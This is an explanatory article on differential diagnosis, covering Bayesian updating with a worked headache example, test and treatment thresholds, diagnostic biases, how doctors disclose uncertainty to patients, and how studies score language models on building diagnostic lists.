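# Communicating a differential diagnosis instead of one confident answer: how medical chatbots handle several plausible conditions

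## What a differential diagnosis is and how doctors use one

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, ordered by likelihood and danger. Doctors need one because thousands of diseases share a limited set of symptoms, so tiredness, chest pain or a headache can fit many conditions. The list usually starts broad and shrinks as the patient answers questions and test results arrive, though it sometimes grows again when a result fits nothing on it.

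People also describe their symptoms to chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text. The LLM builds its reply piece by piece from estimates of which words are likely to come next. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that these are probabilities of words, not of diseases. By default, the chatbot therefore gives one fluent answer, often without indicating how likely its diagnosis is.

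### From findings to a list

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe diagnosis as a loop in *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015). The doctor collects findings by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. The doctor then forms a working diagnosis, which may be a list or a single condition, and decides whether it is good enough to act on or whether to repeat the process.

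A doctor who recognises the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease can diagnose it without listing alternatives. When the findings suggest several conditions, diagnosis takes longer. For each condition, the doctor considers what else should be present if the patient had it, and checks. The best next question or test is the one whose result would differ most between the conditions. Once only one or two remain, the doctor checks the leading diagnosis against everything known about the patient and considers whether more than one disease is needed to explain it all.

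To order the list by likelihood, doctors start from the pre-test probability, which is how likely a condition is before the next test result or finding is known. They usually base this first on how common the condition is among similar patients. Gao and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, where a 20% probability has very different implications for a clinician than a 90% probability.

Doctors also keep dangerous conditions on the list when they are not the most likely, and call these must-not-miss conditions. The National Academies name aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) among the diagnoses that do serious harm if doctors fail to recognise them early. A doctor may therefore test first for a condition with a probability of 3%.

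The likelihood ratio measures how well a finding separates one condition from the rest:

*likelihood ratio = how often the finding occurs in people with the condition ÷ how often it occurs in people without it*

A finding with a ratio of 1 does not change the probability of a condition. A patient with a severe headache will say their head hurts whatever the cause, so that answer has a ratio of 1. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the finding changes the probability. Multiplying the odds before the finding by the ratio gives the odds after it.

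### A worked example with invented numbers

A patient sees a doctor about a severe headache. All the figures in this example are invented. Before the doctor asks anything, migraine has a probability of 80%, subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain, often from a burst artery) 5%, meningitis 2%, and all other causes together 13%. The doctor asks how fast the pain came on, and the patient says it peaked within a minute. In this example, pain peaks that fast in 90% of haemorrhages and 10% of all other cases.

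Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. To apply it, the doctor multiplies each condition's starting probability by the chance that someone with that condition would give the patient's answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 100% again.

| Condition | Before the answer | Chance of a peak within a minute | Product | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
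| Migraine | 80% | 10% | 8.0% | 57% |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 32% |
| Meningitis | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Other | 13% | 10% | 1.3% | 9% |

The products add up to 14%, and dividing each by 14% gives the last column, which adds up to 99 because of rounding. Using odds is faster for a single condition. The odds of haemorrhage start at 5 to 95, and the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9. Multiplying them gives odds of 45 to 95, or a probability of 32%.

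Migraine is still the most likely diagnosis, so a doctor who had to name one condition should name migraine. But a doctor who sent 100 such patients home with that answer would be sending home 32 with blood around the brain. These patients can bleed again, and *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT* (Rawson, Somani and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences of a missed case as severe and often irreversible. Migraine is the best single answer, but giving it alone is unsafe because the decision about what to do next depends on the 32% chance of a bleed.

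The starting figure of 5% is realistic. In *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department with sudden onset severe headache*, Walton, Hodgson and colleagues (2022) looked at eight studies of alert patients whose headache had peaked within an hour, and on average 5.0% of them had a haemorrhage. The likelihood ratio of 9 is probably too high, at least for patients like these. In *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department*, Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues reviewed the records of 588 Norwegian patients. They found a haemorrhage in 9.9% and a thunderclap headache, the kind that reaches full strength almost at once, in about half. Even if every patient with a haemorrhage had a thunderclap headache, so did about 44% of those without a haemorrhage, which means the ratio can be at most about 2.3. A ratio of 2.3 would raise the probability of a haemorrhage from 5% to 11%, rather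 than to 32%.

Doctors would still act on an 11% chance. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, lists thunderclap headache as a red flag for haemorrhage and advises doctors to find out how quickly the pain peaked.

### When to test and when to treat

*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises a standard model, which Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980, of how likely a condition must be before a doctor acts on it. Below the test threshold, the condition is too unlikely to be worth testing for. Above the treatment threshold, it is likely enough to treat without a test. Between the two thresholds, the doctor investigates.

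The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If no test is available, treating is worthwhile when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, where p is the probability of disease, B is the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. This means treating when p is above H ÷ (H + B). If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives examples of a low threshold and a high one. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and speed matters, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

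An imperfect test replaces that single break-even point with two thresholds, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how they depend on the test's likelihood ratios. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Dividing the break-even odds (1 to 4 in the example) by the likelihood ratio of a positive result gives the test threshold, and dividing them by the likelihood ratio of a negative result gives the treatment threshold. For a hypothetical test with ratios of 9 and 0.1, the doctor would neither test nor treat below about 3%, treat without testing above about 71%, and test in between. These figures leave out any harm from the test itself, which narrows the testing range from both ends.

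For a must-not-miss condition, B is usually far larger than H, so the thresholds drop. The Ottawa SAH Rule gives an idea of how much extra testing this can lead to. Under the rule, a patient with a sudden severe headache needs investigating if they have any one of six features, including a thunderclap onset and a stiff neck. Walton and colleagues calculated that the rule picks up 99.5% of haemorrhages, and that using it strictly would also send 76% of patients without a haemorrhage for tests.

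The patient in the worked example has a 32% probability of haemorrhage, so they go for a CT scan. According to Walton and colleagues, CT detects 98.7% of haemorrhages and gives practically no false alarms when it is done within six hours of the start of the headache and a specialist reads the images. A clear scan would lower the patient's probability of haemorrhage to about 0.6% and raise that of migraine to 84%, making migraine a much safer answer. But the probability of meningitis would return to 2%, because a scan for blood does little to rule it out, and the doctor would still need to investigate if there were other reasons to suspect it.

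Whether to keep looking for the haemorrhage again depends on thresholds. The traditional next test is a lumbar puncture, in which the doctor draws fluid from the lower spine through a needle. Rawson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it benefited only patients whose probability of haemorrhage was roughly 2% to 7%. In the studies that Walton and colleagues pooled, the probability was 10.8% before an early scan and 0.15% after a clear one. At 0.15%, doctors would have to investigate about 658 more patients to find one more haemorrhage. Most would stop there, without being certain. The National Academies regard that as normal, because the aim is to reduce uncertainty enough to make a good decision. They also concede that most clinicians never do the calculation formally, so the model describes the logic of the decision better than it describes what doctors do in practice.

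### How doctors lose the list

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first finding or suggestion and too little to later evidence. Premature closure means committing to a conclusion before enough information is available. In practice, the two are hard to distinguish from each other and from confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for an idea one already holds. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) complain that experiments with written cases often cannot separate anchoring from confirmation bias, because a doctor affected by either one keeps the initial diagnosis.

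The best evidence of anchoring in ordinary practice comes from 108,019 visits to emergency departments for US veterans. The patients had heart failure and came in short of breath, which can be a sign of worsening heart failure or of a clot in the lung. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) compared visits where the triage nurse's note mentioned heart failure with visits where it did not. After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors who saw patients with the mention tested for a clot less often (8.8% of visits, compared with 13.4%) and 15.5 minutes later when they did test. Within 30 days, 1.2% of patients with the mention and 1.1% of those without were found to have a clot, so the mention reduced testing even though the risk was almost the same. The data cannot rule out that the patients themselves blamed their hearts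 when they spoke to the doctor.

In radiology, satisfaction of search means that a reader who has found one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss the next. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a cancer in the right breast. Her mammogram also showed an asymmetry in the left breast, the site of a second cancer, but nobody noticed it until a later CT scan. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether such misses happen because readers stop looking too soon. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested this with faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% of the hard-to-see faces when there was nothing else to find, and 50.0% when the same picture also held an obvious one. Among 60 lay people the drop was smaller, from 58.3% to 48.1%, but those who found the obvious face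 and missed the faint one clearly gave up earlier, by almost four seconds, than those who found nothing. These results may not carry over to mammograms, and earlier work with real chest X-rays gave mixed results on early stopping.

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that measured something similar for whole cases. Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each read twelve written cases. Four cases had a misleading feature near the beginning, four had one at the end and four had none. In one case, a man with abdominal pain has the signs of liver cirrhosis, and the misleading feature is an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The students read the history, examination and laboratory results on separate screens while software timed them, and then gave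 the one diagnosis they thought most likely.

| Misleading feature | Accuracy | Errors that matched the misleading feature | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| Late | 17% | 30% | 0.46 seconds |
| Early | 11% | 33% | 0.44 seconds |

Accuracy is an average score in which a partly correct diagnosis counts as half. The misleading feature lowered accuracy significantly whether it came early or late, but the difference between the two positions was not statistically significant. Reading time fell significantly only when the feature came early. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as direct evidence of premature closure, in which the students settled on an idea and paid less attention to the rest of the case, but they acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern. They had also told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, to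 work as quickly as possible and that the first impression is often correct. These instructions are unlikely to have encouraged the students to keep an open mind.

Al Essa and colleagues see premature closure as a result of doctors' confidence in an early, wrong idea, and they blame the misleading information that led to that idea. Many other writers count premature closure as a cognitive bias in its own right.

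In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) goes further and doubts that a bias is needed to explain the results. To the student, the misleading feature is one more piece of clinical information. A computer program that only applied Bayes' theorem would also raise the probability of the wrong diagnosis when given this feature, and Norman reports confirming this by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case. The only effect such a program would not reproduce is a difference between presenting the feature early and presenting it late, because the order of multiplication does not change the result.

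That seems right about the accuracy scores. If a bias would show up as an effect of order, the evidence for one is the gap between 11% and 17%, which could be chance. Norman's account has more trouble explaining the shorter reading times, since a program that weighs every finding wouldn't be expected to skim the later ones. The experiment therefore gives fair support to the idea that an early false lead makes students read less carefully, and much weaker support to the idea that it does more damage than a late one. The students were also beginners, who scored only 27% with no distraction, although Al Essa and colleagues say that residents in earlier studies showed a similar pattern.

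The two sides' views on the remedy are closer than their disagreement suggests. Norman sees little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise biases reduces their errors. Al Essa and colleagues attribute the students' susceptibility to a lack of knowledge, particularly of the findings that distinguish between similar-looking diseases (those with a likelihood ratio far from 1).

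## How doctors tell patients that several diagnoses are possible

A doctor who orders tests for three conditions may name only one of them to the patient, or none. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022), a review of 19 studies, found that doctors admit doubt outright, imply it or don't mention it. They admit it with negative statements such as "I don't know", and imply it with words like "probably" and "could be" or by naming several conditions.

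### What doctors say aloud

In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) gave 36 UK hospital doctors the same four written cases and asked them to say exactly what they would tell a typical patient. The invitation described a study of how doctors communicate differently and did not mention uncertainty, to avoid prompting them.

None of the cases had a certain diagnosis. A man with three years of abdominal pain and diarrhoea had normal test results and probably had irritable bowel syndrome (IBS). A 75-year-old woman had mild anaemia, probably from her rheumatoid arthritis, but her doctor was about to order tests that included one for myeloma, a blood cancer. A 45-year-old man had experienced one unexplained episode of chest pain. A 30-year-old man had experienced a severe headache, and a CT scan within three hours of it was clear.

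| Case | What the doctor did | Share of doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel symptoms | Discussed alternatives to IBS | 53% |
| Anaemia | Named a benign cause | 83% |
| Anaemia | Mentioned cancer | 42% |
| Chest pain | Admitted having no clear explanation | 36% |
| Headache | Admitted having no clear explanation | 25% |
| Headache | Mentioned how reliably the scan detects a bleed | 39% |
| Headache | Said when to return, but not that a diagnosis might have been missed | 77% |

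In the bowel case, half of the doctors presented IBS as a definite diagnosis, and only one said it might be wrong. Each of the 36 doctors accounts for almost 3 percentage points, so small differences between these figures mean little.

Some omissions matter more than others. A doctor who did not mention the limits of the scan in the headache case left out very little, because a haemorrhage is very unlikely after a clear early scan. In the anaemia case, many diagnoses were still possible, and more than half of the doctors planned to test the woman for a blood cancer without telling her that cancer was a possibility.

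The doctors were also speaking to an interviewer, and a real patient might have looked frightened or asked about cancer. Studies of consultations nevertheless had similar findings. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 studies. In one of them, Robins and colleagues analysed recordings of 263 visits to US primary care doctors, who spent less than 1% of the average visit explaining their thinking about the diagnosis. In another, Seaburn and colleagues observed how 23 doctors responded to actors presenting ambiguous symptoms, and 13 tended not to acknowledge the ambiguity.

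### Why doctors disagree about saying it

When Cox and colleagues asked the 36 doctors to explain their choices, many said they wanted to avoid worrying the patient, whether or not they mentioned serious conditions. Most thought that mentioning an unlikely but serious condition would cause worry, and many used euphemisms such as "something sinister". A few thought that not mentioning it was more worrying, because a patient who already feared cancer would go home not knowing whether the doctor had considered it.

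Doctors disagreed about how discussing uncertainty would affect patients' trust. Some expected to look incompetent if they admitted doubt, while others expected to lose the patient's confidence if the right diagnosis turned out to be one they had never mentioned. Some feared that talking about false negatives would lead patients to demand more tests, but one doctor hoped that an open discussion would help patients see why another test would add nothing.

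Other reasons were more practical. Several doctors thought the possible causes of anaemia were too many to list, or that most patients would not have heard of myeloma. One named cancer so that the patient would call about the results if the hospital lost track of them. Most of the doctors had received no formal teaching on the subject.

The doctors also adjusted what they said to the patient, but some would explain more to an anxious patient and others less. *Pediatric clinician perspectives on communicating diagnostic uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar split among 20 clinicians interviewed in Texas. Some discussed uncertainty more openly with more educated parents, and others less openly. What a patient hears therefore depends partly on how the doctor expects that patient to react.

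### How patients react

The best-known experiment on the wording is *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (Bhise, Meyer and Menon, 2018). Seventy-one parents in a large US city each read one of three randomly assigned versions of a story about a doctor seeing a child with three weeks of abdominal pain, then answered 37 questions online. In the first version, the doctor was "not sure" about the diagnosis. In the second, the doctor gave a broad differential, saying that the pain could come from one disease or from others. In the third, the doctor named the "most likely" diagnosis.

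Parents who read "not sure" thought the doctor was less technically competent than parents in the other two groups did. They also had less trust and confidence in the doctor and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. Parents responded comparably to the broad differential and the "most likely" diagnosis.

Naming several conditions did no visible harm compared with naming one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to give patients a list. But with only about 24 parents per version, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so the broad differential may still have slightly reduced trust in the doctor. The parents were chosen because they were easy to recruit, and Dahm and colleagues report that 89% of them were women. They also judged an imagined visit, and parents who intend to follow instructions may not do so.

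The wordings also differ in the information they give, not only in directness. The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you're not sure* paraphrases the first as "I'm not sure which disease this is" and the second as "it could be this disease or that disease". Only the second tells a parent what the doctor is considering. Parents may have reacted to the missing information as much as to the admission of doubt.

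Other studies fit that explanation, though none tests it directly. In the 2021 review, Cox and colleagues describe a survey by Ogden and colleagues of British family doctors (GPs) and their patients. "Let's see what happens" was among the phrases that most damaged patients' confidence, even though a doctor who says it isn't openly admitting ignorance. Patients did not mind a doctor looking something up in a book or on a computer, and some saw it as a good sign. The doctors underestimated how badly patients would take spoken expressions of doubt. Dahm and colleagues also cite a study by Gordon and colleagues of 43 men at a clinic for US veterans. Patients were more satisfied when the doctor openly expressed uncertainty, but only if the doctor also gave information, talked positively and treated the patient as a partner.

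Epstein and colleagues found that doctors who said "I don't know" did not get worse ratings. However, they observed the doctors in visits with actors playing patients, while the ratings came from the doctors' real patients, who were not at those visits.

In a larger experiment, reported in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025), 111 members of the UK public watched two videos of a doctor explaining either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed doubt both openly and indirectly in one video and acknowledged none in the other. The researchers randomised the order of the videos and kept the rest of the doctor's speech and manner the same.

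An estimated 64% of viewers preferred the video with more uncertainty (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%). It also worried viewers more, by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Viewers' trust in the doctor and ratings of the doctor's competence did not differ significantly between the videos, though both estimates were slightly higher for the uncertain doctor. Some viewers said that hearing which conditions the doctor had considered reassured them. Others disliked the "what ifs", and one found it unsettling to hear that cancer was unlikely but not that it was ruled out.

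These results do not necessarily contradict those of Bhise and colleagues. The uncertain doctor in the videos said much more than "not sure", explaining which conditions the tests were looking for and what they could not exclude. The viewers also saw both versions, whereas a real patient hears only one and cannot know what the doctor left out. About three-quarters of the viewers had a degree and two-thirds were 50 or older, although education did not detectably affect their preference.

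### When patients hear only the benign diagnosis

None of the 19 studies that Dahm and colleagues reviewed examined how leaving out uncertainty affects patients' experience of care. The most troubling evidence comes from interviews by Black and colleagues, described in Cox and colleagues' 2021 review, with 27 patients whose cancer was found after an emergency visit. Their GPs had earlier given many of them a benign working diagnosis without discussing what else it might be. Some then explained away their continuing symptoms and delayed going back. Fear of cancer or of embarrassing tests may also have led them to hold on to the benign explanation.

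Interviews like these cannot show how often this happens, because Black and colleagues spoke only to people whose benign diagnosis had been wrong, not to the many whose benign diagnosis was right. The interviews do show how a sensible working diagnosis can cause harm when the doctor knows it is provisional but the patient understands it as final.

The same thing happened in a case of appendicitis that an Australian GP reported to Bhasale and colleagues. The doctor first diagnosed gastroenteritis, and the patient did not understand that this diagnosis was provisional. Poor communication about the need for further assessment was the main factor in five of the 142 diagnostic incidents in that study, so better explanations would probably have prevented only a small share of them.

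Patients can also worry when doctors say nothing. Hauken and colleagues interviewed 20 young Norwegian adults who had survived cancer, many of whom had undergone invasive tests without understanding why. One had gone home and searched for every symptom online, and said, "It's worse not to know".

Doctors try to limit the harm from a wrong working diagnosis by safety-netting, which means telling patients what changes they should come back for, and how soon. This was common in all four cases in the 2024 study, but the doctors usually didn't explain the reason for the advice. In the bowel case, they told the man to return if he saw blood or lost weight, but only one explained that these could be signs of bowel cancer.

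Researchers have not established that giving the reason makes patients more likely to seek further help, though it should, because patients who know what a symptom might mean have more cause to act on it. In the video study, Cox and colleagues asked viewers how likely they would be to seek help if the symptoms persisted or got worse, and found no significant difference between the videos. Most viewers already said they were very likely to return, which left little room for an increase. The question was also hypothetical, so viewers did not have to find the time or bus fare for a visit.

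### Whether sparing patients worry justifies silence

The UK's medical regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), instructed doctors in its 2020 guidance to tell patients when a diagnosis is uncertain. The law is less clear. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court required doctors to disclose the material risks of treatments, but Cox and colleagues say it is uncertain whether this duty extends to a differential diagnosis. In the US, a 2012 case in Wisconsin established that doctors could have a duty to disclose diagnostic uncertainty.

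The argument for telling patients less rests on the duty not to harm. A patient with probable IBS has a very small chance of bowel cancer, and may lose weeks of sleep if told about it, with no medical benefit. Withholding information on such grounds is called therapeutic privilege, and the GMC allows it only in exceptional circumstances. The doctor must believe that the information would do serious harm, which means more than that the patient might become upset or refuse treatment.

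*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) argues that worry is not always a harm. It uses a comparative definition, under which an event harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. A patient who worries about a possible clot, and so goes back to the doctor when the breathlessness returns, may be better off for having worried. Worry counts as a harm when it is out of proportion to the risk, when it stops someone functioning, or when they can do nothing to reduce the risk.

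They argue that even when disclosure causes harmful worry, the harm must be weighed against the benefits. Disclosure lets patients take part in decisions about their own care and protects their trust. Doctors who routinely withhold information out of kindness may also weaken trust in the profession as a whole.

The doctor cannot know the consequences in advance, because neither the true diagnosis nor the patient's reaction is certain. Cox and Fritz reply that the doctor should go by the consequences that can reasonably be expected, as when prescribing a drug that usually cures but occasionally causes a severe reaction. Their argument therefore depends on how well doctors can predict reactions, and the evidence suggests that they have little basis for doing so. In the video study, neither demographic characteristics nor a questionnaire on tolerance of uncertainty predicted which video a person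 would prefer.

Asking patients what they want to know has limits, because someone who has never heard that a clear scan can miss a bleed will not ask about it. Cox and colleagues add that patients from minority groups tend to ask fewer questions, so a doctor who waits to be asked may leave them knowing less. They conclude that doctors who are unsure of a patient's wishes should lean towards disclosure, because most people prefer it.

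The appeal to the majority is the weakest step in the argument, because about a third of the viewers preferred the other video and we don't know how strongly anyone felt. If the minority suffered badly, their distress could outweigh the mild satisfaction of the rest. The small average increase in worry makes that unlikely, but the viewers did not have the symptoms themselves. Disclosure still looks like the better default, because patients can ask to hear less more easily than they can ask about diagnoses no one has mentioned.

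### A leaflet for primary care

In *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty*, Khazen, Mirica and colleagues (2023) tried to make it practical for doctors to disclose uncertainty in a short appointment. The work was done in Boston and funded by the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals. The researchers asked experienced primary care doctors to talk through four cases, including one of a new headache and one of an enlarged lymph node in a patient with a history of lymphoma. They used the doctors' wording to draft a two-page leaflet and a guide for clinicians, then showed both to patients.

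The 25 patients in the focus groups wanted something shorter. Some read the general explanation of diagnostic uncertainty as legal cover for the doctor, and one said, "I want answers not excuses". They also worried that a leaflet might replace the conversation. The final version is a single page with six parts:

- the most likely diagnosis and a brief differential
- what to watch for, and the next steps
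- how the illness should improve, and over what time
- the limits of the examination and tests
- how and when to contact the clinic
- space for the patient's own notes

The doctor fills it in by dictating to voice recognition software during the visit, while looking at the patient and pausing for corrections. The patient takes home a printed copy. Khazen and colleagues had hoped to use the same text as the doctor's assessment in the medical record, but it proved too hard to write for both the patient and people reading the record.

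Two doctors tried the leaflet with 15 patients, all of whom thought it improved their care. Both doctors had helped develop the leaflet, and the trial had no comparison group, so it shows only that motivated doctors can use the leaflet and that patients like it. It is still unknown whether the leaflet helps patients remember more or return sooner when they should.

### What a good spoken differential contains

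A doctor does not have to list every possible diagnosis. The patients in Boston wanted less text, and some of the UK doctors were probably right that a full list of the causes of anaemia would overwhelm most people. It is most useful to name the leading diagnosis, with a word such as "probably" to show that it is provisional, and any must-not-miss condition that the doctor is testing for or cannot quite rule out. The experiment with parents suggests that naming these conditions is better than only saying "I'm not sure". The doctor should also explain what the tests have and have not ruled out, what will happen next and how long recovery should take.

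If the patient with the sudden headache from the previous section has a clear early scan, the doctor could say that this is probably a migraine. The doctor could explain that the main concern was bleeding around the brain, and that a scan this early can still miss a bleed, though it rarely does. The doctor could add that the headache should fade over the next day or two, and that the patient should call the clinic if it does not. The patient should also be told to return to hospital at once if the headache suddenly becomes severe again or if a fever, a stiff neck or drowsiness develops, because these could be signs of a bleed or meningitis.

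That takes less than a minute to say. Most of the 36 doctors gave the headache patient some form of instruction to come back, but only one explained that this was to make sure the doctor had not missed something serious.

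## How well models build the list when they are asked for one

In April 2026, two teams in Boston published opposite results, 17 days apart, on how well models list the conditions a patient might have. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reported that models often failed more than 80% of questions about the differential. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) found that a model built better lists than two senior doctors did for patients in a real emergency department. Both teams tested o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference, which comes mostly from the scoring.

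### Two ways to score a list

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first k entries on the list, so top-1 accuracy counts only the first entry and top-10 accuracy counts any of the first ten. An exact match requires the list to contain every condition in an expert answer key and nothing else.

Suppose the patient with the sudden headache has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and a model listed migraine, haemorrhage and meningitis, in that order. The list is wrong by top-1 accuracy but right by top-3 accuracy. If the answer key also includes a clot in the veins of the brain, the list is wrong by exact match, even though it contains the patient's diagnosis.

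Top-k accuracy ignores every entry except the correct one, so nine absurd alternatives score as well as nine sensible ones. Exact match scores the whole list, but it penalises a missing haemorrhage and a missing sinus infection equally. It also depends on the experts' opinion of which conditions a doctor could not yet rule out, and other experts might choose different ones.

Researchers also have to decide how close a diagnosis must be to count as correct. Many use the Bond score, which gives a list 5 if it includes the exact diagnosis, 4 if it includes something very close, and less if the connection is looser. Brodeur and colleagues used it on 143 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which an expert works through a puzzling real case. An early version of o1 put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. When the researchers also accepted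 diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful, the figure for the same lists rose to 97.9%.

### Difficult cases scored by top-k accuracy

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google model with extra training on medical text, on 302 cases from the same journal series. They gave it the text of each case and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses.

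Twenty US specialists in internal medicine worked on the same cases, two to a case. Each doctor first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One of the two then revised their list using search engines and medical references, while the other could also use AMIE. A specialist who had read the full case, including the answer, marked where the correct diagnosis appeared on each list.

| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
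|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE always gave ten diagnoses and the unassisted doctors typically gave six, but the longer list did not explain its lead. When the researchers counted only as many of AMIE's entries as the doctor had given for that case, AMIE still scored about 59%. AMIE also led on the 159 cases in internal medicine, the doctors' own field, with a top-10 accuracy of 61.6% against 34.6% for the unassisted doctors. The doctors also saw scans and tables of test results, which AMIE did not.

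Search helped doctors put the correct diagnosis first almost as much as AMIE did, but AMIE helped more with including it lower on the list. Doctors using AMIE added a correct diagnosis that their list had lacked in 73 cases, compared with 37 for doctors using search. Doctors removed a correct diagnosis they had already written down in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search.

The doctors who used AMIE would have done better if they had simply copied its ten suggestions. McDuff and colleagues concluded from interviews that the doctors tended to anchor on their own first lists. Having to commit to a list before seeing AMIE's may have encouraged this. The doctors also discarded suggestions they considered wrong or irrelevant, which probably improved some lists but removed the right answer from others. The experiment did not measure how much each behaviour contributed to the doctors' worse results.

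These cases contain enough clues for an expert to solve them, and few patients arrive with such a complete and well-organised history. The top-10 accuracy of 59% also doesn't measure the quality of the other nine entries. The specialists judged those separately and thought that only 55% of AMIE's lists contained every reasonable candidate, even though AMIE beat the doctors by a wide margin.

### Textbook cases scored by exact match

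Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, along with much older ones. In each case, the model reads the patient's history and examination findings and answers questions about the differential, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Some questions test general medical knowledge. Each model worked through the full set of cases three times, answering 258 questions each time, for a total of 16,254 responses.

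Medical students marked the answers against the manual's key. An answer received full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. The failure rate is the share of questions on which a model did not get full credit. According to a HealthDay summary, failure rates exceeded 80% for the differential in all 21 models and were below 40% for the final diagnosis.

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, gave a different impression in its press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. It said that every model had failed to give an "appropriate differential diagnosis" more than 80% of the time, and Euronews (2026) reported the result in nearly the same words. That figure counts every answer with at least one mistake, but most readers would take it to mean that four out of five lists were useless.

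The press release also said that every model gave a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the failure rates, which HealthDay described only as below 40%. The hospital group probably took its figure for final diagnoses from a scale that gives partial credit and its figure for differentials from one that does not.

### How high accuracy becomes an 80% failure rate

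With partial credit, the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. For the differential questions alone, it was about 75%, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. The same answers can have a failure rate above 80% when scored by exact match, because the model must then be right about every option in a question.

If a model judges each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 20% chance (0.82⁸) of getting all eight right. The table shows how quickly the chance of a perfect answer falls.

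| Chance of judging each option correctly | All correct with 4 options | All correct with 8 options |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32% | 10% |
| 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% |

Real mistakes are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a case will probably get several options wrong together. Perfect answers should therefore be somewhat more common than the table suggests. But with six options and independent mistakes, an accuracy of 75% would give a failure rate of 82%, so the reported failure rates are roughly what we would expect from the reported accuracy and are not evidence of an additional weakness.

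The team's previous study shows how much the scoring matters. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested an early ChatGPT on 36 cases from the same manual and gave a point for each correct decision. It scored 60.3% on the differential questions and 71.7% overall, which they called impressive. Three years later, newer models scored about 75% on the differential questions, but the press release focused on their failures.

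The team's 2026 composite score, PrIME-LLM, makes results look lower for a similar reason. The score is the area of the shape formed by plotting a model's accuracy in the five types of question on a five-sided chart. Area grows with the square of length, so a model that scored 80% on everything would get 0.64. The models' scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, and Rao and colleagues present this wider spread as a sign that raw accuracy hides important differences. But PrIME-LLM and raw accuracy ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

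### Whether the models settled on one answer too early

Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors preserve uncertainty while models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Such premature closure would matter a great deal to patients, but the researchers did not measure it, because they did not count how many diagnoses each answer offered. Their failure rate also treats leaving out a correct condition and including an incorrect one as the same mistake. A model that never ruled anything out would therefore fail almost every question, even though it had not settled on one answer.

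In the 2023 study, Rao and colleagues explain that the differential questions ask which of several conditions the doctor cannot yet eliminate, so they are not quite requests for a list. Eliminating conditions is an important part of keeping a differential, but the questions test whether a model can rule out the right conditions more than whether it can generate the possibilities.

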